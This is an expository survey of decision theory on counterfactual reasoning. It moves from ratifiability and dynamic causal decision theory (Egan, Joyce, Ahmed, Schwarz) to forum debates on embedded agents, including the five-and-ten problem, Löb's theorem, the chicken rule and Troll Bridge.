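Before deliberating, the assassin thinks shooting has a probability of $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.28$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a lesion is $0.21/0.28 = 0.75$ for someone who shoots and $0.09/0.72 = 0.125$ for someone who doesn't. The comparison therefore changes as the assassin becomes certain of either choice:

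| Assassin's state of mind | Probability of a lesion | Value of shooting | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deliberating | 0.3 | 4 | 0 |
| Certain of shooting | 0.75 | −5 | 0 |
| Certain of refraining | 0.125 | 7.5 | 0 |

An assassin who is certain of refraining assigns probability zero to shooting, so the evidential value of shooting is undefined, but its causal value is 7.5. The assassin can easily work out that shooting would be better, but then has a reason to shoot and can't remain certain of refraining. Certainty of shooting is just as unstable, because the assassin would then expect to miss.

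An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest causal value once the agent supposes that it has irrevocably chosen it. In a case like this one, act $a$ is ratifiable if for every alternative $b$

$$\sum_K P(K \mid a)\, u(a, K) \;\geq\; \sum_K P(K \mid a)\, u(b, K).$$

Both sides use the beliefs of an agent that chooses $a$, and only the act in the payoff function changes. Nash's test has the same structure, with the others' strategies in place of the hypotheses $K$. An agent that is certain of $a$ can apply the test to $a$ without conditioning on $b$, which has probability zero. Checking whether $b$ would be ratifiable is harder, because it requires $P(K \mid b)$. The assassin who is certain of shooting can make this check only by keeping the population figures, in which 12.5% of those who refrain have the lesion.

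Neither of the assassin's acts is ratifiable, and tossing a coin doesn't help. If the coin is independent of the lesion, deciding to toss it leaves the probability of a lesion at 0.3. At that probability, shooting is worth 4 and refraining is worth 0, so the assassin would prefer shooting to following the coin.

Egan thinks that causal decision theory tells the assassin to shoot and that refraining is the only rational choice. Joyce denies both claims. He thinks the initial values of 4 and 0 are correct as evaluations, but that the assassin should not act on them yet. They leave out the evidence that the assassin is now inclined to shoot, and they rank shooting first even though the assassin gives it a probability of only 0.28. Joyce holds that an agent should act on its evaluations only when they reflect all such evidence and the agent can be confident of choosing the option they rank highest.

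Joyce models the rest of the deliberation with a procedure from Brian Skyrms, in which the probability of an act rises if its value is above the agent's current average. One version of the rule multiplies the act's probability by its value and divides by the average value. Adding 20 to each payoff keeps all the values positive. Shooting is then worth 24, refraining 20, and the average is $0.28 \times 24 + 0.72 \times 20 = 21.12$. The probability of shooting rises to $0.28 \times 24/21.12$, or about 0.32. If 70% of people with the lesion and 10% of the rest still shoot, this raises the probability of a lesion to about 0.36 and lowers the value of shooting, without the added 20, from 4 to about 2.7. The process stops when the probability of a lesion is one half. Both acts are then worth 0, and the assassin can perform either without being irrational.

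The probability of shooting at this point depends on what the assassin keeps fixed. If the rates of shooting with and without the lesion stay at 70% and 10%, the probability is $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.4$. If instead the lesion rates among those who shoot and those who refrain stay at 0.75 and 0.125, it is 0.6. Joyce leans towards 0.4, which suits an agent that sees its choice as partly an effect of the lesion, but he says he has no principled argument against 0.6.

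Joyce's conclusion implies that the assassin will regret either act as soon as the assassin chooses it. Joyce accepts this because no other act would avoid regret. Egan's defenders could say that any theory that permits the assassin to shoot, and so probably miss, is mistaken. They would then have to explain why someone certain of refraining should ignore a shot worth 7.5.

Levi would not let the assassin begin this deliberation with these numbers, because a 30% probability of a lesion, together with the figures of 75% and 12.5%, fixes the probability of shooting at $(0.3 - 0.125)/(0.75 - 0.125) = 0.28$. An agent that may not assign a probability to its act therefore cannot assign one to the lesion either, and the causal formula cannot be applied without it. Spohn's argument that act probabilities have no use also fails in Joyce's model, because there they are evidence about an act's consequences,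 even though they are not in themselves a reason for the act.

### Leaving a plan that has several steps

So far the agent has had one choice to make. An agent with several choices also needs to know what it would do after leaving its plan. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The case builds on Newcomb's problem, in which a highly reliable predictor has filled a box according to what it expects the agent to choose.

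In Ahmed's version the agent takes either one closed box or that box together with an empty one. The closed box contains \$100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and otherwise nothing. Before opening it, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting on "right" wins \$25 or loses \$75, and betting on "wrong" wins \$75 or loses \$25. The totals in dollars are:

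| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One box, bet "right"** | 125 | −75 |
| **One box, bet "wrong"** | 75 | 75 |
| **Two boxes, bet "right"** | 25 | 25 |
| **Two boxes, bet "wrong"** | 175 | −25 |

When the time comes to bet, the agent should choose "right", since the predictor is almost never wrong. If it expects to bet this way, and is confident that the predictor expected one box, it should take one box and collect \$125. But taking two boxes and betting on "wrong" would bring \$50 more whatever the predictor expected. Ahmed takes this to undermine a standard argument for causal decision theory, which is that nobody should choose an act they know to be worse for them than some identifiable alternative. He argues that if this is a good principle for single acts, it should also hold for sequences of acts.

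Schwarz answers that the agent controls only its present choice. Suppose it is about to take one box and considers taking two. In the table, taking two boxes yields \$175 only if the agent then bets on "wrong". But after taking two boxes, it would be almost certain that the predictor had foreseen this, so it would bet on "right". With \$100 in the box, it would lose that bet, so leaving the plan is worth \$25, not \$175.

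In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz shows that being able to choose a whole plan can be a disadvantage. He adds the option of tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee. An agent that could bind itself to a complete plan cannot settle on taking one box and betting on "right", because it would then prefer to take two boxes and bet on "wrong". Its only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet on "wrong", which is worth \$75 on average if the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty. On the theory Schwarz prefers, an agent that makes the choices one at a time takes one box, bets on "right" and gets \$125. It does better because it can stably intend to take one box, so the predictor fills the box.

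Dmitri Gallow raised a case in the comments on that post that is less comfortable for causal theorists. An agent chooses one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay \$60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. The predictor puts nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, \$100 in the next box and a bill for \$100 in the remaining one. Suppose the agent has taken A and thinks it will keep A with probability $x$. Keeping A is then worth $100x - 100$ and switching to B is worth $100x - 60$. Switching is better by \$40 for every $x$, so the agent can make the comparison even if it is certain of keeping A. The agent therefore pays \$60 for B, which the predictor has left empty and which the agent could have taken for free at the start. Schwarz replied that much depends on whether the predictor can foresee how an undecided agent ends up acting, but he called the case worrying.

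Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* describes a choice between two doors, with no bets or exchanges. The left door leads to a box containing \$7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and the agent may take one. A psychologist has worked out which of the two the agent would take if it went in, and has put \$10 in that box and nothing in the other. The agent plans to go left and is certain that it will. It has no reason to prefer black to white and no idea which it would pick.

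A plan to go right and take the black box is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$ dollars. The same is true for the white box, so going left is the best of the three plans. But the psychologist has put the \$10 in whichever box the agent would take if it went right, so going right is worth about \$10. Going left is therefore a mistake, even though it is the best plan and the agent is certain it will follow it.

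The two calculations treat the unknown choice of box differently. When the agent values the plan "right, then black", it keeps the contents of the boxes fixed and supposes that it takes the black one, even in the case where it would actually have taken the white one and the black one is empty. When it values going right, it supposes that it takes whichever box it is disposed to take, and the contents match that disposition. If the psychologist had to guess, and the guess and the choice were independent and each equally likely to be black or white, going right would be worth only \$5 and the agent should go left.

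The mismatch also arises only if the agent is unsure which box it would take. If it thinks it would take the black box with probability $q$, the plans to go right are worth $10q$ and $10(1-q)$, and going left beats both only when $q$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. Schwarz proves a general result of this kind for causal decision theory. Suppose a plan has the highest value for an agent that is certain it will follow that plan. Each step is then also the best choice at that point, provided that the agent always knows what it would do later after each choice it could make now, and is sure that taking the planned step would lead it to carry out the rest of the plan.

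An agent that lacks this knowledge can still avoid the mistake at the two doors. Schwarz suggests allowing plans that leave some choices open, such as "go right". The agent can value this plan at \$10 without knowing which box it would take, because it knows how the boxes' contents depend on which one it would take.

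## 2009 to 2021: the argument that a maximising AI can simulate choices it will not make

Schwarz's agent can assign a value to going right while it is certain of going left, because it knows how the contents of the boxes depend on its choice. Anyone building such an agent also has to specify the calculation that produces this value. Anna Salamon raised this problem in a 2009 post on the design of artificial agents.

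Salamon considered any algorithm that lists possible actions, estimates the payoff it would get if it took each one, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Chess programs and scheduling software work this way, and people do too, at least roughly. Such an algorithm would also run on invented estimates, so Salamon wanted to know what distinguishes useful estimates from invented ones.

The machine that runs the algorithm is a deterministic physical system. If it is going to take action $a_1$, then it is considering an impossible event when it computes what would happen if it took $a_2$. It needs an interpretation of "if I take $a_2$" that it can combine with its other information without predicting a violation of the laws of physics.

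A commenter called timtyler saw no problem, arguing that an agent that is still calculating does not know what it will do, so none of its options contradicts what it knows. If it did know, it would stop calculating and act. This is close to Levi's view that an agent certain of its choice has finished deliberating.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the agent has to be ignorant of which action is best, not of which action it will take. An agent that does whatever it expects itself to do can be talked into anything. If someone convinces it that it will shoot itself, it does, which makes the expectation correct. Another commenter compared such an agent to a calculator that answers "2 + 2" with "whatever I output for 2 + 2", an answer that would be true whatever the output was.

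The correction matters for an agent that is certain it will take the five-dollar bill. On timtyler's view, that agent has nothing left to work out. On Yudkowsky's view, it does, unless it has also established that five dollars is the most it can get. Even then, it could repeat the comparison as a check. Not knowing the best action gives an agent a reason to calculate, but it isn't obvious that an agent must lack that knowledge to be able to calculate.

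Gary Drescher's talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) describes an agent in a computer-generated world, with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. The program fixes everything that will happen. The agent goes right because it has worked out that it would fall if it went left, so its reasoning about the fall helps ensure that the fall never happens. Some might object that the agent makes no choice because the outcome was already fixed. Drescher compares this to objecting that a computer doesn't really add up a list of numbers because the total was already fixed. He acknowledged that he offered no formal theory of "what would be the case if".

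### An assumption that lasts for one prediction

Drescher had also found that this kind of reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose an agent can choose among actions $A_1, A_2, \ldots$, where $A_n$ is worth $n$. The agent knows that it maximises utility and that $A_7$ is worth 7. If it supposes that it chooses $A_6$, it can infer that no other action is better, and therefore that $A_6$ is worth at least 7, when $A_6$ is worth only 6.

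Yudkowsky pointed out that this inference is sometimes reasonable. If the agent lost its memory and learned from a trustworthy source that it had chosen $A_6$, it should conclude that $A_6$ had looked best. The mistake is to draw the same conclusion about an action the agent is only considering.

Wei Dai answered with a version of his updateless decision theory. The program takes each action in turn and computes what the world would yield if the program's output were that action. It gets 6 for $A_6$ and 7 for $A_7$, then returns the action with the highest number, without making Drescher's inference at any step.

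Dai did not want to ban the assumption that $A_6$ is best, because it can be useful while the program is making its prediction. If this agent chooses $A_6$, a very similar agent about to face the same decision probably will too, and the prediction should include that. But the program keeps the assumption only on the prediction subroutine's stack, the memory that holds a subroutine's working data until it finishes. When the subroutine returns its result, the assumption "pops off the stack and goes away", and a separate routine then assigns a payoff to the predicted outcome.

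Someone asked why the agent would bother to predict the consequences of $A_6$ if it already "knew" that $A_6$ was better than $A_7$. Dai suspected that the questioner was thinking of the procedure as a person who might lose interest. Another participant said that a computer can simulate a sheet of paper with "1 + 1 = 3" written on it without concluding that 1 + 1 = 3.

Yudkowsky still wanted exact rules for which conclusions the agent may use outside the simulation. The agent must be able to use the payoff of 6, or the simulation is useless, but it must not use the conclusion that "$A_6$ is the best action". Dai built this separation into his program, which relies on a component he called a mathematical intuition to work out what follows from each possible output.

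### From the model to the comparison

These exchanges contain an argument that nobody in them sets out in full. Let $M$ be the agent's model of the world, a function that takes an action and returns a predicted outcome, and let $u$ be the payoff of an outcome. The agent takes

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \, u(M(a)),$$

the action with the highest predicted payoff.

As in Nash's test, the probability of an action is not one of the inputs, so the agent can run $M$ on an action $b$ without believing that it will do $b$. The agent may already know that it always takes the action with the highest payoff, but it cannot work out the payoffs from this. Once it has computed them, it can infer, perhaps with complete certainty, that it will take $a^*$. This certainty depends on a comparison that included $u(M(b))$, so it cannot have prevented the agent from computing that number. The certainty does not change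 the number either, since running $M$ on $b$ again gives the same result.

If $M$ also accepts whole strategies, the agent can run $M$ on a strategy that always picks the worst action. An AI that is sure it maximises utility can therefore simulate a strategy that does not, just as a game theorist can compute a player's payoff from a move that the equilibrium rules out.

A chess program routinely evaluates moves it will not make. Suppose it counts a pawn as 1, a knight as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and compares two captures. If its knight takes a rook, the opponent will take the knight, for a net score of 5 − 3 = 2. If its queen takes a pawn, the opponent will take the queen, for a net score of 1 − 9 = −8. The program plays the knight move. Its code guarantees that it will not play the queen move here, partly because that move scores −8.

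If the program looks further ahead, it has to assume something about its own later moves. Suppose that after losing the queen it could save a threatened rook or let it be captured. The queen move scores −8 if the program saves the rook and −13 if it doesn't. Chess programs usually score a move as if good play will follow, which makes the blunder an isolated slip of the kind Selten assumed. A programmer could instead have the program score the move as if more blunders will follow.

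One of Salamon's commenters explained why the method works in chess. If the program could use every true statement, it would combine "I play the queen move" with "I play only the highest-scoring move" and "the queen move does not have the highest score". These contradict one another, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A chess program avoids this because its programmers let it use only the position, the rules and the assumption that the opponent replies well. A usable counterfactual needs a similar specification of which facts to keep and which to drop.

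Some of the earliest AI systems were planners that were given a list of possible actions. *Possibility and Could-ness*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, describes how their designers specified a starting state, a goal and the actions that lead from one state to another. In chess, the rules also supply the list of moves. A robot looking for food in a forest has no such list, as another of Salamon's commenters observed, and it needs some way to divide what it could do into options before it can compare them.

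### The comparison with game theory

John Wentworth, another writer on artificial agents, wanted a version of game theory in which the players are physical mechanisms. When a commenter questioned whether agents need counterfactuals, he answered that in game theory "expected off-equilibrium behavior (a.k.a. counterfactual behavior) matters". His example is a kidnapper who threatens to shoot a child unless the parents pay a ransom. The parents are going to pay, but to decide that, they need a belief about what would happen if they didn't. The kidnapper had to consider the same possibility before taking the child.

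The commenter replied that these are possible futures, not counterfactuals. Wentworth answered that the parents and the kidnapper are made of atoms and that, for the purposes of the theory, each will take only one of the "possible" actions. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the calculation is the same as in the entry game. The shooting is off the equilibrium path, so nobody receives its payoff, but the parents pay to avoid it. Wentworth's example doesn't settle whether the kidnapper would shoot if the parents refused, which depends on the kidnapper's motives at that point.

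Soares and Fallenstein draw a similar connection, describing causal decision theory as the method that statisticians, economists and game theorists use under the name "potential outcomes", and that many narrow AI systems use implicitly as "decision networks". In the version they discuss, a causal graph represents the environment, and the agent's action is a single node in it. To evaluate an action, the agent sets that node to the action and works out what follows.

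*Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem* asks how to find the beliefs and goals of bacteria, markets and brains. A critic argued that nobody can infer an agent's off-equilibrium strategy from its behaviour, because the behaviour never includes it. In comments on the post, Wentworth accepted this for an agent whose workings are hidden, but someone who knows the mechanism, as a game theorist usually does not, can examine directly what the agent would do in other situations. In Perea's game, no record of play could show whether player 2 would choose $e$ or $f$ after player 1 gave up the certain 3. If player 2 were a program, anyone with a copy could run it from that position and see. The program could do the same if it had a copy of itself.

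The parallel is also weaker because the agent is part of the game it analyses. Its calculations help determine what it does, and other agents may read them, whereas a game theorist's calculations have no effect on the players.

### Whoever acted differently would not be this agent

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), posted to an online forum, presents a problem in which an agent chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. A commenter called Shminux asked why an agent that knows its own actions would reason about taking different ones. The agent could examine its algorithm, see that the algorithm takes the ten, and stop there. Shminux argued that anyone who took the five would be a different agent, whose payoff is a separate question. Shminux thought this view would remove the difficulty, but would require giving up the illusion of making conscious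 decisions.

Vladimir Nesov asked what use the examination is if the agent cannot act on its result. Logic does not force an algorithm to do what it predicts it will do, because the algorithm can contain any rule that leads from a prediction about itself to an action. If the rule is to do the opposite of whatever it predicts, it can never predict its own action correctly. Decision theorists call this the chicken rule, because the agent plays chicken with the universe.

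Yudkowsky's point from 2009 supports Nesov. If the algorithm is "predict which note I will take, then take it", the prediction comes true whether it is the five or the ten, so self-examination cannot select the better note. An algorithm that reliably takes the ten must have another step that compares the notes, which requires a value for the five.

Shminux answered that an agent whose self-examination gives a wrong result needs a better tool for analysing algorithms, and that it doesn't matter whether the algorithm is its own. Nesov disagreed because an agent usually can't tell whether the situation it is reasoning about is real. For example, in a case from Drescher, a predictor simulates an agent that sees \$1,000 in a small transparent box and a million dollars in a large one. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the predictor puts the million there for the real agent. Otherwise,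 it leaves that box empty. An agent that would take both boxes sees the million only in the simulation, but its choice there determines what it finds in the real situation.

The chicken rule doesn't prevent every bad inference. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* notes in its discussion of brain scans that an agent might prove nothing about its choice and still derive a contradiction from facts correlated with the choice, such as which number it will imagine first.

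*Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* describes a more general form of Shminux's position, called counterfactual nonrealism. On this view, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. The paper's other view is that an agent's source code depends on the policy it chooses, so an agent considering another policy should suppose that it has different code. The simulation argument can still hold under nonrealism, because the agent needs numbers that lead it to good choices, whether or not those numbers describe a fact. But a nonrealist cannot say that the chess program's −8 is correct in the way a forecast can be.

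Salamon's worry about the laws of physics is a version of the same objection. In a deterministic world, a different action seems to require either a breach of the laws or a different past. Drescher accepts a different past. He describes a property that the universe had a billion years ago if and only if the laws of physics lead from its state then to his raising his right hand now. If he raised his hand, the universe would have had the property, although raising his hand doesn't cause it. On the account in Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022), if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the initial conditions would have been the same, as long as everything causally independent of the choice stays fixed.

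### Questions about a lookalike

In the same discussion, Douglas Reay thought that some questions about an agent's departures from its policy are about another agent. His example is Big Brad, a robot lumberjack who rides into town with two chainsaws and notices people crossing the street to avoid him. When he asks why, a pedestrian says, "Well, what if you attacked us?" Brad knows he would never do this, so at first the question seems to him like asking what would happen if 2 + 2 were 3. But the pedestrian doesn't know Brad's values, so Brad can take the question to be about a robot that the pedestrian can't tell apart from him and that does attack people.

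This explains the pedestrian's fear, and it resembles Bob's problem in the centipede game, where Bob has to decide what kind of player would have continued. It helps less when Brad has to evaluate an attack himself. A robot that attacks people presumably has different aims, and it may have prepared for the attack. Brad needs to know what would happen if he attacked with his own body from his present position, and he has to judge the result by his own values.

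*A Rephrasing of and Footnote to an Embedded Agency Proposal* uses the example of a professor who considers slashing the tyres of his own car. If he asks what the act would imply about him, he gets strange answers. Because he is sensible, he would infer that he must have had an excellent reason, perhaps that the car was sinking in a river and he needed the air in the tyres. The proposal instead has him imagine a copy of himself with this one decision already made, and ask what happens to the copy, without considering why it decided as it did.

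The method can fail if others can read the agent's reasoning. For example, an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma might cooperate only if this gets the other side to switch from defecting to cooperating. A copy whose decision is already made never switches, so the opponent defects against every copy. With the payoffs used earlier, the copy that cooperates gets 0 and the copy that defects gets 1. The agent therefore defects, although the two might have cooperated and received 3 each. To prevent this, the proposal assumes that other agents treat a decision made in advance the same as one made on the spot. The text acknowledges that this is an extra constraint, and that the outcome depends on exactly how the opponent reasons.

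### Being selectively blind

An absurd belief about an action one won't take can be harmless. Demski gave the example of a person who knows he will take a ten-dollar bill rather than a five, and thinks he would have to be blind to take the five, but still gets ten dollars. An equally absurd belief about taking the ten would cost an agent five dollars, as in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent always took the five, it would never find out that the belief was false.

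In 2021 a commenter, Ian Televan, doubted that this was a general problem, because people get along well with careless counterfactuals. When he compares an action worth 10 with one worth 0, he imagines taking each. If he thought harder about the worse one, he would notice that he is determined to take the better one, which makes the imagined situation impossible. He said he doesn't notice because he is "selectively blind" to certain details.

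Demski agreed that people seem to do this, and that the problem disappears if an agent draws a boundary between itself and its environment and ignores what it knows about its own source code. But he and Garrabrant wanted a theory for agents that use all their knowledge and draw no such boundary. The remaining task is to formalise selective blindness so that it reliably gives good results.

This objection shows that the simulation argument relies on $M$ leaving out the facts about the agent that settle its choice while keeping those that affect the outcome. The rules of chess make that separation easy, but a physical agent cannot make it perfectly. In the exchange with Dai, Yudkowsky mentioned that a computer's transistors exert a gravitational pull on their surroundings, so an exact simulation of the outside world would depend on parts of the computation that have not happened yet.

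Other readers disputed how much this matters. Abe Dillon argued that an agent always controls a definite set of things, just as a processor has a definite number of pins. The commenter dxu answered that physics doesn't label any arrangement of matter as an output. An opponent might learn something from the heat a computer gives off, or read the hardware directly, and an agent that counts only its official outputs as actions would overlook this. Dillon's boundary is good enough for the banknote example, but it fails when someone else can observe the agent through other channels.

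People may have found a workable compromise. David Manheim suggested that they reason with a simplified model of themselves. At 10 p.m., someone with a report due at 10 a.m. can work out that writing until 3 would produce a bad report, that a few hours' sleep would more than make up for the lost time, and that they should decide now because they will think less clearly at 1. Their model of themselves includes getting tired and making mistakes, but not which plan they will choose, so they can try out every plan in it. Manheim added that people also learn from what has happened to others like them, and that a new kind of AI would have no such record.

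Demski later came to think that an agent's counterfactual expectations must equal its conditional ones. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) argues that if they differ, someone can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Requiring them to be equal would bring $u(M(b))$ back into line with the evidential value of $b$. Demski admitted that evidential agents behave foolishly in a problem called Troll Bridge. The requirement also can't be applied when the agent gives $b$ probability zero, because the ratio that defines the conditional expectation then has a zero denominator.

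### What the simulation keeps fixed

The simulation argument bears most directly on one of the three questions about a deviation, which is what the others would do. If $M$ contains their replies, the agent can look up the reply to a move it is certain not to make. It can also work out what it would do later if it includes a rule for its own later moves, as the chess program does. Simulating a move doesn't settle what would be true if the agent's whole policy were different, because changing the action in a model doesn't change what other people already believe about the agent.

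In a follow-up post, Salamon used Newcomb's problem to show that the answer depends on which part of the model the agent changes. In the usual version, a transparent box holds \$1,000, and an opaque box holds a million dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque one. Suppose the agent changes only the node for its action, and thinks the million is there with probability $p$. Taking only the opaque box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$, so it takes both. If it instead changes the node for its own circuitry, which the predictor has scanned, and the scan is reliable, then one-boxing circuitry leads to a million dollars and two-boxing circuitry leads to \$1,000, so it takes one. An agent using Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory changes the output of the abstract computation it carries out, and also takes one box. This agent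 would cooperate with a distant player who was likely to be running the same computation, even if neither could inspect the other.

All of these agents can simulate actions they will not take, even when they are certain what they will choose. They disagree because they hold different things fixed in the simulation.

Garrabrant gave an example with no money in boxes. An agent and an opponent each show heads or tails, and the agent wins if the coins match. The opponent cannot foresee which side the agent will show, but it knows the probability $p$ with which the agent shows heads. It shows heads if $p$ is below one half and tails otherwise. The agent's chance of winning is then

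$$\min(p,\ 1-p).$$

At $p = 0.1$ the opponent shows heads and the agent wins one time in ten. If the agent simulates showing heads just this once, with the opponent's coin fixed, it expects to win for certain, but a policy of always showing heads would always lose. The best policy is $p = 0.5$, which wins half the time.

Garrabrant was answering a commenter called Gurkenglas, who wanted to give every action an infinitesimal probability so that the agent never has to divide by zero. In his view, this amounts to giving the agent a private source of random bits and a promise that the bits affect nothing else in the world. The agent uses that promise to work out what stays the same when it acts differently, and Selten's assumption about trembles played the same role. The promise can be false if an opponent responds to the agent's probabilities or learns from what the agent does in other possible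 worlds.

In all these examples, whoever built the model included a place where the agent can insert an action. Vladimir Slepnev's *What a Reduction of "Could" Could Look Like* starts with a model that has no such place. A deterministic world program calls a deterministic agent program and returns a payoff, so the agent has to work out from the code what payoff another action would bring.

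## 2010 to 2026: agents that reason about their own source code

Slepnev's agent can read its own source code and that of the world program, so the only things it doesn't know are those it has not yet worked out. It searches for proofs, up to a maximum length, of sentences of the form "if I output $a$, the world returns $u$". It then outputs the action with the highest proved $u$.

*What a Reduction of "Could" Could Look Like* applies this to Newcomb's problem. The world program calls the agent twice, once to fill the opaque box according to the agent's choice and once to see which boxes the agent takes. The agent can easily prove from this code that taking only the opaque box returns \$1,000,000 and that taking both returns \$1,000, so it takes only the opaque box. It doesn't need a list of consequences because it infers from the code what its output affects, including the contents of a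 box filled in advance.

A reader objected that an engineer could get the same result by replacing each call to the agent with a fixed answer, running the world program once for every possible answer and comparing the payoffs. Slepnev agreed that proof search adds little to this, although proof search also works when the world contains a second program that provably gives the same answer as the agent. He called his method completely impractical; its purpose was to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider actions it will not take.

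A commenter explained that, leaving aside the limit on the length of proofs, the agent can prove at most one payoff for each action, even though a false condition implies everything. Suppose the agent takes $x$ and can prove two different payoffs for $y$. Then it can prove that taking $y$ leads to a contradiction, and therefore to any payoff, including one higher than the payoff of $x$. But in that case the agent would have taken $y$. The agent can't use this argument itself, because the argument assumes that the agent's logic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

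This does not guarantee a sensible number for an untaken action. The agent gets the payoff it has proved for the action it takes, because taking that action makes the condition true. For the other actions, the number is only what the search happened to find. Another reader imagined an agent that relies on a module to judge how probable such sentences are. Action 1 would yield 1,000 and action 2 would yield 5, but the module is 99% confident that action 1 would yield 1 and that action 2 would yield 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both of the module's sentences are now true, the one about action 1 because its condition is false, so counting false statements would not reveal the module's error.

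### The five-and-ten problem

That module was invented to mislead, but valid proofs can put an agent in the same position. In *Embedded Agency*, the world program returns 5 if the agent takes the five-dollar bill and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "taking the five yields $x$, and taking the ten yields $y$" with $x > y$. If it finds one, it takes the five. If it finds none in the time available, as one would expect, it takes the ten.

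It does find one because of Löb's theorem. The theorem states that if the agent's logic can prove $\Box S \to S$, where $\Box S$ means "$S$ has a proof in the agent's logic", then it can also prove $S$.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $L$ is provable, then $S$". Suppose $L$ is provable. Then "if $L$ is provable, then $S$" is also provable. So is "$L$ is provable", because proofs can be checked within the logic. Together these give a proof of $S$, and since the logic has $\Box S \to S$, $S$ is true. This reasoning proves that if $L$ is provable, then $S$. That statement is equivalent to $L$, so the reasoning also proves $L$. $L$ is therefore provable, and $S$ follows.

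Now let $A$ be the agent's action, $U$ the payoff, and $S$ the sentence "taking the five yields 5, and taking the ten yields 0":

$$S:\quad (A = 5 \to U = 5)\ \text{ and }\ (A = 10 \to U = 0).$$

1. Suppose that $S$ is provable.
2. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof in which the five yields more than the ten, so it takes the five.
3. The world program returns 5, which makes the first half of $S$ true.
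4. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half is also true, because its condition is false.
5. $S$ is therefore true if it is provable. This reasoning uses nothing except the two programs, so the agent's logic can reproduce it and prove $\Box S \to S$.
6. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves $S$.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Since the search has a limit, step 6 strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which logicians have also proved.

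All the agent's beliefs are true. It can also prove that taking the ten yields 10, which is compatible with $S$ as long as it doesn't take the ten. But its program acts only on a proof that favours the five. Such a proof produces a spurious counterfactual, which *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines as an evaluation that is too low and that the agent can prove only because it is self-fulfilling. More thinking time doesn't help, since the agent needs a long search to find the proof.

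The problem might lie in this agent's design, which treats the five and the ten differently. A web edition of *Embedded Agency* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead considers an agent that accepts any proof of what the two notes yield and takes the better one. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the correct payoffs follow from two lines of code.

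This works only when the world program is simple. If the program reaches the same payoffs through a long calculation, a proof of the correct payoffs has to follow that calculation, but a spurious proof can bypass it and may then be the shortest.

Slepnev's agent has some protection against spurious proofs because it waits until the search ends and then takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. If it has proved that the ten yields 10, a proof that the ten yields 0 does no harm. It loses this protection when the proof of the correct payoff is too long to find. In March 2012, a post on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this work took place, gave an example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs for agents of this family.

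### Doing what one has proved one will not do

The chicken rule targets the step at which the agent's knowledge of its own choice makes $S$ true. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take the ten. If it finds one, it takes the ten. Otherwise, it does the same for the five. If the agent's logic is sound, it never finds such a proof, because a proof that it won't take the ten would cause it to take the ten, making the proof's conclusion false.

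The derivation fails with this rule. Suppose again that $S$ is provable, so the agent can prove that taking the ten yields 0. It can also prove from the world program that taking the ten yields 10. Both can hold only if it doesn't take the ten, so it can prove that it won't. The chicken rule then makes it take the ten, it gets 10, and $S$ is false. The logic thus proves that $S$ is false if it is provable, but Löb's theorem requires a proof that $S$ is true if it is provable. In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's post, Garrabrant noted that an agent with the chicken rule will eventually prove the correct payoffs for both notes.

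However, Garrabrant pointed out that the rule's inventors had in mind a reasoner that knows everything that follows from what it knows. A program that finds theorems in a haphazard order might prove "I take the five, and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the five". The rule does not respond to the longer sentence, which could still complete the loop.

### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a problem that remains even for an agent that searches for every payoff it can prove and takes the action with the highest one. The agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent.

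Suppose that the agent crosses and that its logic proves that crossing yields −10. An agent that has proved this will cross only if it has also proved a better payoff for crossing. The logic then assigns two different payoffs to crossing, and it can also prove, by running the agent's program, that the agent crosses. The logic is therefore inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing yields −10. So if the logic proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing yields −10. By Löb's theorem, the logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent wades through the stream.

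Staying off the bridge is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove that its logic is consistent. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded is odd, because its logic is in fact consistent and the bridge would have held.

One reader thought the reasoning was sane, because the agent would have to prove that crossing is safe before it could cross. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent logic can do. The reply was that a chess player has to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane. If the player instead assumes that only a mad player would make the move, and would then make more bad moves, the player may avoid the move only because it looks mad, and the move may look mad only because the player avoids it.

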